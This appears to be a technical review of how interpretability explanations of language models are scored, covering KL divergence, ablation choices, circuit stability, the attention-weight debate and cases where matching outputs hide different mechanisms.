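A weak predictor can make a good explanation look useless. Using several predictors helps if the researcher reports each one's results as well as the average. Researchers can also test each predictor on an artificial model with a known explanation, as Mills and colleagues did, to see whether it can use accurate information. If the explanations are for people, then people are the relevant predictors, and language models may not benefit from the same explanations. In *ALMANACS*, written reasons and lists of important words helped people predict hiring decisions but didn't help GPT-4.

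Scoring probabilities also requires the predictor to express its confidence accurately. In the test with the artificial model, GPT-4's unaided predictions had a KL divergence of 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always giving the average probability. An explanation could lower that score simply by making GPT-4 more cautious. A researcher could check for this by using a separate set of questions to correct the predictor's over- or underconfidence, both with and without explanations, before comparing the scores.

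### Answers leaked by the explanation

Hiding the class names is one way to stop a predictor from solving the task on its own. If "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", the predictor has to learn what Class_0 means from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that explanations can then score well by revealing the hidden names. An explanation that only linked each anonymous class to its real name, such as Class_0 to "surgeon", beat every real explanation method, despite containing nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't fully prevent this, because synonyms could reveal them too. Poché and colleagues recommend including an uninformative explanation like this as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it may be getting its score from leakage.

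Mills and colleagues never show the predictor an explanation of the test question, which prevents a more direct leak. Counterfactual simulatability also withholds that explanation, but an explanation of one question can still contain the answer to a closely related one, as in the Office of Eastern Medicine example.

Replacing a model's explanation with one from another model helps to separate information about the explained model from general information about the task. Mayne and colleagues did this with models that had given the same answer to the original question. Models' own explanations consistently led to better predictions than the substitutes, even when the substitutes came from stronger models. Both models would have access to general information about the task, so this result is better evidence of model-specific content than the normalized gain alone.

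### Models that state their own probabilities

If models have information about themselves that others lack, a researcher could skip the explanation and ask a model how likely it is to give each answer. The stated probabilities would be Q, and the model's actual probabilities would be P.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict how a fixed target model's answer would change after someone deleted part of the input, such as a hint, or replaced an internal signal. A trained copy of the target generally did better than other models with the same training, even when those models were more capable. But the copies predicted only whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be, so the results don't include a divergence between stated and actual probabilities.

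Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, measured such a gap for distributions specified in the prompt. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. If we treat the coin's stated odds as Q, the TVD is 0.67 and the KL divergence is about 3.0 nats.

The same thing happened with more complicated distributions. In five of the six families tested, the model identified the type of distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time. Yet its samples had a median TVD from the target of 0.37 to 0.82, depending on the family, after subtracting the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. Larger models that weren't trained on the task did no better on a separate set of distributions. Training on the task cut the probability of "Heads" to 4.1%, which was still eight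 times too high.

If the model in this experiment had been asked to forecast its own behaviour, and had assumed that it would follow the instructions, it would have predicted that it would answer "Heads" 0.5% of the time and been badly wrong. None of these studies asked a model to forecast the probabilities of its own answers and compared the forecast with P, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

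A predictor model can write its probabilities down, or the researcher can sample its answers and count them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested both methods on distributions of people's choices. Most general-purpose models were closer to the human distribution, by Wasserstein distance, when they wrote the probabilities down, while models specialized in predicting human behaviour tended to do better with sampling. But written probabilities aren't always reliable. When Arabi and colleagues had their small model list the probability of each outcome, the lists had a median TVD of 0.71 from the distributions in the prompt.

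## How the scores vary with inputs, samples and ablation method

An average KL divergence can hide large errors on a few inputs. It also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the explanation, such as which sentences the researcher tests and which values overwrite the ablated signals. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from studies of circuits, because a researcher can rerun the same circuit with one choice changed.

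### A million pairs of sentences

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which the published circuits for indirect object identification, Docstring and Greater-Than do worst. For each behaviour, they took 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the activations for resampling ablation, and computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all one million pairs.

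Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired the prompts more freely than the original studies had. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the original studies would have used a replacement with different names but the same house and basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed replacements such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". They defend this pairing by pointing out that the published account of the circuit involves only names, so the place and object shouldn't matter. They also ran a million pairs matched in the original way.

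| Behaviour | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

For indirect object identification, free pairing raised the mean almost ninefold but less than doubled the maximum. The original pairing gave a respectable mean of 0.59, but its worst pair scored more than 15 standard deviations above that. In each of its ten worst listed cases, the circuit's top answer was the giver. For example, after "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob".

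Seven of those ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the dataset. With free pairing, six of the ten do, but four of those six repeat one sentence about Erica and Justin, and the worst case involves a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the freely paired results by object, kisses and necklaces scored especially badly at the high percentiles, though some other objects also scored badly. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but they haven't identified those parts.

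The replacement prompt can also cause a failure. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases with free pairing used the same replacement, a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", even though the original functions had no such argument. The word must have reached the output through the overwritten signals.

Some of the divergences look too large for a single next-word prediction. One sentence about Erica and Justin has a KL divergence of 13.35, yet the model and the circuit both rank "Erica" first. The top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so "Erica" can contribute at most 10.8 nats. The total may include divergences at earlier words, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso don't say which positions they counted. If earlier words are included, free pairing would raise the total there too, because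 the paired sentences differ in place and object.

### Large divergences with the same top answer

On the Greater-Than task, the ten worst cases with free pairing had KL divergences of 5.12 to 5.31, but the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten. These cases come from only two test sentences, one about a dispute that began in 1694 and one about raids that began in 1788, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than ten separate sentences would be.

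These sentences score badly because they allow few correct endings. After "from the year 1694 to 16", only 95 to 99 are valid. The replacement sentences all have years ending in 01, which leaves 98 valid endings. If the model gave every valid ending the same probability, the KL divergence between its outputs on the two sentences would be log(98/5), or 2.98 nats. For a dispute that began in 1620, it would be log(98/79), or 0.22 nats. A circuit whose output keeps some of the uncertainty from the replacement sentence will therefore have its highest divergences on late start years, even if it still ranks the same year first as the full model does.

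With the original pairing, the ten worst cases had divergences of only 0.54 to 0.60, but the model and the circuit had different top answers in six of them. For sanctions that began in 1520, the model's most likely ending was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are valid, so the difference matters to someone predicting the exact year but not to someone who only wants to know whether the model picks a later one.

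### How many inputs bound a percentile

The 99th percentile is the divergence that 99% of inputs don't exceed. A researcher could estimate it with the 99th percentile of a sample, but that would be too low about half the time. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead take a slightly higher value from the sample and calculate how likely it is to be high enough:

1. Measure the divergence on n independent inputs, and sort the results from lowest to highest.
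2. Choose a percentile p, such as 0.99, and a safety margin ε, such as 0.005.
3. Use the value at position (p + ε)n, rounded up, as the upper limit.

This limit is too low only if at least (p + ε)n of the inputs fall below the true percentile. Each input falls below it with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that at least that many do.

For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, 95% confidence requires 1,049 inputs. The limit is then the sixth-highest value, the 1,044th in ascending order. On average, about 10.5 of the 1,049 inputs should exceed the true 99th percentile. The limit falls below the true percentile only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time.

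The million pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts on each side, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as about 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence with the same margin. A limit on the 99th percentile doesn't limit the error on the remaining 1% of inputs. It also covers only the kinds of prompt in the sample, and they expect larger errors on other kinds, such as one where Mary plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

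### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe an ablation by six choices:

- the size of the model's units, such as layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite a unit's whole output, a single connection or a complete path
- the replacement value
- the token positions to overwrite
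- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then rescored the published circuit for indirect object identification, measuring its logit difference as a percentage of the model's. The original researchers had overwritten whole attention heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and got 87%. Overwriting individual connections instead gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when the replacement values were resampled rather than averaged, and when token positions were ignored. Depending on the combination, the score could be above 100% or below 0%, and a negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. The test closest to the original hypothesis, with individual connections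 and specific positions, gave a median well over 100%.

These percentages can't be converted into KL divergences. But if a different ablation changes the circuit's logit difference, it also changes Q. The table of free and original pairings shows how much the choice of replacement alone can change KL.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The original researchers divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. An unnormalized KL divergence avoids this problem, but dividing each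 input's KL by a baseline reintroduces it.

Resampling can also push the output towards a particular wrong answer. A proposed circuit in Pythia 2.8B names the sport an athlete plays, out of three possibilities. Overwriting the whole model with averages gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. With resampling, accuracy falls to 0%, because the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling, though it was only meant to show where the model retrieves the fact.

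The choice of ablation method can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same in every input. Resampling therefore replaces the signal with an identical one, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the connection is essential.

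Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits using resample ablation but treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, so all three of their search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to test individual connections and compared the results with the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to fit the claim. Zero ablation suits a circuit that is supposed to include the decision to output a name, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose between the names.

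### Later tests of the ablation method

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search deleted. This more generous test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

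The replacement value also made a large difference. With resampling, the circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mean ablation left accuracies between 14% and 68%, and zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports similar sensitivity for Docstring circuits built with resampling. Under mean ablation, a circuit in Gemma 3 1B and another in Llama 3.2 3B scored 0%, while a circuit in Llama 3.2 1B scored 92%.

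Resampling can also be the harder test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a resampling condition from causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Makou and colleagues selected their circuits by resampling, which may explain why those circuits did best under it.

Some conclusions hold when the ablation method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. They set the removed signals to zero, and their conclusions held when they used averages instead. Comparisons between circuits may therefore be more stable than the scores, if all the circuits are ablated the same way.

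### Resampled data, changed settings and added noise

The result of a circuit search also depends on which examples are in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate from a sample. They used fast approximations of activation patching to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, then repeated the search with bootstrap resamples, freshly generated datasets, and paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap resample is a new dataset of the same size drawn from the original with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others drop out.

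They measured circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers, along with KL divergence. They measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. Their published averages aren't directly comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for one task, subject-verb agreement, on which the Llama models had very high errors. Leaving that task out gives these averages:

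| Data | Circuit error | Standard deviation of KL, relative to its mean | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 38% | 12% | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 16% | 4% | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 15% | 5% | 0.80 |

The KL divergence varied much less than the circuits did. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, its standard deviation across bootstrap samples was only 4% of the mean, but the average overlap between two circuits was 0.33. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and its circuit has a single connection.

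Bootstrap resampling can still understate how much a score depends on the data. For indirect object identification in the standard Llama, the average circuit error was 66% with resampled data and 15% with new datasets. The standard deviation within each group was less than a tenth of the mean, so a researcher who saw only one group could not have predicted the other result from its spread.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings while keeping the data fixed. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings gave circuit errors of 19% or 20% and nearly the same KL, but one of those six circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. The seventh setting, which used averages calculated separately for each token position, doubled the error and made KL about nine times as high.

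The six circuits had between 10 and 28 connections, so ablation overwrote almost all of the model in every case. Their scores could be similar because the overwritten part largely determined the output, rather than because the circuits were equally good. Scoring an empty circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

Another experiment used corrupted inputs made by adding random noise to the token embeddings. Changing the amount of noise changed both the circuit error and the circuits found in GPT-2 small. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2, near the middle of the tested range (0.01 to 5) on a logarithmic scale.

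Méloux and colleagues' KL values can't be compared with those in other papers. For indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama, the average is 0.0000093, although the circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. By Pinsker's inequality, the average TVD would be at most about 0.002, so the model's top two answers would have to be almost tied on most inputs. The software may have averaged the terms of the KL formula over the vocabulary instead of adding them, although Méloux and colleagues don't describe doing this. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the sum would be about 1.2 nats.

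### What to report with a divergence

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, and Méloux and colleagues ask them to report how much their results vary. For a circuit with an average KL divergence of 0.59 nats, a report that others could compare with their own results might include these details (the figures are invented):

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,049 new sentences from 15 templates, none of them used to find the circuit |
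| Ablation | Each connection outside the circuit takes its value from a sentence with different names but the same place and object |
| Direction | D(P‖Q), with corrupted signals copied into a normal run |
| Token positions | Signals overwritten at every position, divergence measured only at the last |
| Baseline | 4.4 nats with every connection overwritten |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.53 nats across sentences; average of 0.55 to 0.64 nats across 100 resampled datasets |
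| Tail | 99th percentile of at most 2.9 nats with 95% confidence; highest value 8.8 nats |

The direction needs two parts because copying clean signals into a corrupted run is a different test. According to Miller and colleagues, the clean signals can travel through connections that aren't in the circuit, so the test may attribute effects to the circuit that other parts of the model produced.

Researchers should also report two measures of spread. The standard deviation across sentences shows how unevenly the circuit performs, while the range of the average across resampled datasets shows how precisely they have measured that average. If they repeat the search on each resampled dataset, they should also report how much the resulting circuits overlap.

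For an explanation without ablation, the second row would describe how the researcher derived Q, such as the instructions given to a predictor. In either case, listing the worst few inputs with both sets of outputs would show whether a high divergence means that the circuit predicted the wrong recipient for the necklace or only that it predicted the year with less confidence.

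## Cases where outputs match but mechanisms differ

An explanation can have a small divergence on every input a researcher tries and still be wrong about how the model works, because different mechanisms can produce the same output distribution. Several studies have built such cases.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested researchers' common practice of presenting the words with the highest attention weights as the reasons for a text classifier's output. In their classifiers, an encoder read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and used them to average the vectors. A final layer turned the average into label probabilities.

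Jain and Wallace argued that if the words with the highest attention weights were the reasons for a model's output, very different weights should produce a different output. They tested this by changing the weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output. They also searched for weights as far as possible from the originals, by Jensen-Shannon divergence, that kept the output within a TVD of 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering).

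The search often found alternative weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69 nats. In one example, a classifier gave a film review a 1% probability of being positive, and its weights highlighted the word "waste". Alternative weights highlighted "was" instead and gave the same probability. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

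With two labels, the final layer in effect gives each word's vector a score, s, and the output depends only on the weighted average of the scores:

probability of positive = σ(Σ αₜ sₜ)

Here αₜ is the weight on word t, and σ converts a logit into a probability. Suppose three words have scores of −4, −5 and −6. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives an average of −5, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Both outputs are 0.7%, so the TVD is zero, but the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words and are as far apart as possible. Film reviews in the study averaged 179 words, so many different weightings can give the same average score.

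In one exception, changing the attention weights usually changed the output when a classifier detected diabetes in a patient's hospital notes. Jain and Wallace suggest that the classifier relies on a few words in the notes that strongly indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for weights separately for each text, with the attention layer detached from the parameters that compute its weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be right without being the only right one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their weights, and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

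Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word the same weight hardly affected performance on two news datasets. On one, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets because weights that barely affect performance can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

For the other four, they trained a second model to imitate the first model's outputs while using different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

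TVD(outputs) − λ × KL(attention weights)

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. They then tested whether each set of weights was useful to a simpler classifier that looks at each word in isolation. These are the results with λ at 0.001:

| Dataset | TVD between outputs | JS divergence between weights | Simple classifier's F1, equal weights | F1, original weights | F1, second model's weights |
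|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.051 | 0.646 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.030 | 0.576 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.038 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The first paper's main claim held up, since a single trained model can give nearly the same outputs as another while weighting the words very differently. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the original search considerably overstated how far the weights could move at a given TVD. When they set λ to zero, so that the second model had to match only the outputs, its weights stayed close to the originals, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.04 to 0.10. Matching outputs therefore tended to produce similar weights in these models, but didn't guarantee them.

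The last three columns support a weaker claim for attention, that the original weights contain information about which words are useful. Those weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets, while the second model's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. This doesn't show that the original classifier relied on the useful words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution when looking for one true account of a model in its attention weights.

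Later papers narrowed the result. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and inference between sentences, but could not produce different weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) compares a projection of the weights instead of the weights themselves. When the adversarial outputs were close to the originals, the projected weights were close too, presumably because the projection removes differences that cancel out in the average. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a high divergence between weights could mean the second model found a legitimate alternative explanation, and that checking this requires knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

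### Two circuits with the same truth table

The same problem arises with circuits, even when every output matches exactly. Both circuits below compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The first circuit computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the "or" gate is on and the "and" gate is off. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either gate is on.

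| A | B | A or B | A and B | Output | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network computes XOR by the first method and a researcher explains it by the second, every divergence between the two circuits' outputs is zero. Swapping internal signals can expose the mistake. Suppose the researcher runs each circuit on A = 1, B = 1, but replaces the second gate's output with the value it has on A = 0, B = 0. The first circuit's output changes from 0 to 1, while the second's stays at 0. The circuits give different outputs in 12 of the 24 possible swaps that replace one gate's value with its value on a different input.

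This works only if the researcher knows which signals in the network correspond to which gates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested what happens when the researcher doesn't know this. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

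One study looked for explanations of a network that computes XOR in two directions. Starting from the network, it listed the subnetworks that compute XOR by themselves and looked for ways to read their neurons as logic gates. It found many such subnetworks and several valid readings of each. Starting from the algorithm, it took two candidate sets of gates and looked for neurons that behave as the gates would when their activations are swapped between inputs. Both candidates passed every swap test, each in several places in the network.

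Part of the freedom comes from labelling, because neuron activations are continuous and the researcher decides which count as 0 and which as 1. If a neuron in the first layer has a different activation on each of the four inputs, there are 14 ways to label its activations using both 0 and 1, and each makes the neuron a different gate. The labels in later layers have to be consistent with those in earlier ones, which rules out many combinations but evidently not all.

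Different explanations of one network can be compatible if, for example, one is more detailed than another. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as conflicting only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way. They left open whether researchers should insist on a unique explanation. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

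A function with four possible inputs allows few tests of an explanation, so these results may overstate the problem for larger tasks. But a language model has far more components in which to find a competing explanation.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Language models rarely devote one neuron to one variable, so researchers usually look for variables in combinations of neurons. They test causal abstraction, the claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm, as follows:

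1. Run the network on two inputs and store the vectors at some layer.
2. Convert both vectors into new coordinates with an alignment map, φ, in which one block of coordinates represents one variable of the algorithm.
3. Copy that block from one converted vector to the other.
4. Convert the result back with the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network.
5. Check whether the network's top answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

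Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses gradient descent to learn a linear φ. Causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and some evidence suggests that models represent certain concepts nonlinearly.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm, given some fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different vectors at the layer in question. The vector then contains all the information in the input, so a sufficiently flexible φ can compute the algorithm's variables from it and store them in the right blocks. Another is that the remaining layers can produce every possible output, so the inverse of φ can produce a vector that leads to the output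 the algorithm requires. φ then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. With a nonlinear φ, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on swaps for indirect object identification, a task that an untrained model can't do. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do it either, but the team could align them with the algorithm too. As training progressed, simpler choices of φ were enough for perfect accuracy.

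Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear search could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A partial remedy is to run the same search on a randomly initialized copy of the network, much as Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit searches on shuffled weights. If the random copy scores as well as the trained network, the accuracy is not evidence about what the network learned.

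### Different circuits, apparently the same mechanism

Because circuits are not unique, it is also risky to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. The 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found for copying a repeated sequence came from an experiment on word frequency. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They searched for a circuit three times under each condition in each of the five models.

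The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but connections found for one band also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between bands did not break the computation either. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits, so Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. A researcher who compared only the diagrams might therefore wrongly conclude that the model copies rare and common tokens in different ways.

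A test may find no difference because it is too weak. To check for this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signaled that the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another signaled that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules, and the same series of tests detected the difference in those models.

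The tests could have missed an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 (on a scale from 0 to 1), depending on the model. They also compared connections between whole components, so they could not detect specialization within a component. With those limits, the result extends non-uniqueness from toy networks to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

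### Switching on an inactive path

An intervention can also create the mechanism it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs its input, x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so it doesn't affect the output on any normal input.

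Suppose a researcher wants to find where the network stores its input. The researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and copies in signals from a run on an input of 5. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying the signal along a direction that combines the first two units equally has the same effect. It changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

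Both interventions produce exactly the same output, so no measure of output divergence can distinguish them. One acts on the third unit, the only unit that carries the signal when the network runs normally. The other uses variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the inactive unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They looked for the signal that encodes which of the two names came first in the sentence. They replaced it with the signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model favour the wrong name. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to carry this signal, although earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

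An MLP's hidden vector in this model has 3,072 numbers, and a matrix reduces it to 768 before later layers can read it, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the output. The table shows what happened when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions. It also shows the results for a direction found in the running sum that the layers add to, where they defined the disconnected part as whatever the heads that copy names can't read.

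| Signal copied | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and copying the whole MLP slightly helped the model name the right person. By contrast, the direction in the running sum passed both checks. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original direction.

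They recommend these two checks for any direction that seems to carry a signal, along with several others:

- measuring whether normal inputs differ along the connected part of the direction
- checking whether later components read from a similar direction
- testing on sentences with new names, objects and templates
- looking for directions in the running sum where possible, because every earlier component's contribution at that position has to pass through it

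The illusion also affects attempts to edit a model's knowledge. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They show that a popular method of editing facts by changing an MLP's weights works in roughly the same way. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

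Alternatively, the MLP may actually represent the signal, but in two parts whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar directions should then exist in nearly every MLP between two components that exchange a signal.

### Models with known mechanisms

These arguments would be easier to settle if researchers knew the true mechanism, and some test models are built so that they do. The Tracr compiler turns a program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench supplies partly artificial transformers with specified circuits. Makou and colleagues checked their tests on trained models whose mechanisms were less fully known, because ablation confirmed only which groups of components each rule needed.

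Before scoring even a known circuit, researchers have to work out which connections its computation requires. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used InterpBench circuits that list components and some of the connections between them. One circuit listed 30 connections, but keeping only those left out part of what its components contributed to the output. Reproducing the specified computation required 587 connections. After this correction, the ten circuits used in the paper matched their models' answers at least 97% of the time.

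The published circuit for the Docstring task, which researchers worked out from an ordinary trained model, matched the model's answers only 34% of the time. Circuits known in advance are therefore a better standard of correctness, but the models that contain them are simpler than the ones researchers most want to explain.

### When KL divergence ranks the worse circuit higher

Geng and colleagues used both kinds of model to test whether KL divergence can choose between two circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit in two ways:

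- its mean KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts
- its top-answer agreement with the model on 100 other prompts, always using resampling ablation

A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence also had the lower top-answer agreement. For the Greater-Than task, the second measure instead counted a circuit's answer as right if it was any year later than the one in the prompt, whether or not the model gave the same answer.

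The first tests used circuits that no search algorithm had chosen. Each was a reference circuit with some of its components or connections removed and the same number added from elsewhere in the model. The edits replaced between one component or connection and 75% of the circuit. For each ablation used to compute KL divergence, the table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the divergence misranked on the four tasks from ordinary language models. In the acronym task, the model completes the initials of a phrase.

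| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the ten InterpBench tasks, the rate under resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. In some cases, KL divergence ranked a circuit with worse agreement above the one the model was known to contain.

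Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that search algorithms had actually found. They ran ACDC, edge attribution patching with and without integrated gradients, and a method called Edge-SP that learns which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same method. These are the combined results for the four ordinary language-model tasks, with the average loss of agreement in the misranked pairs in brackets:

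| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
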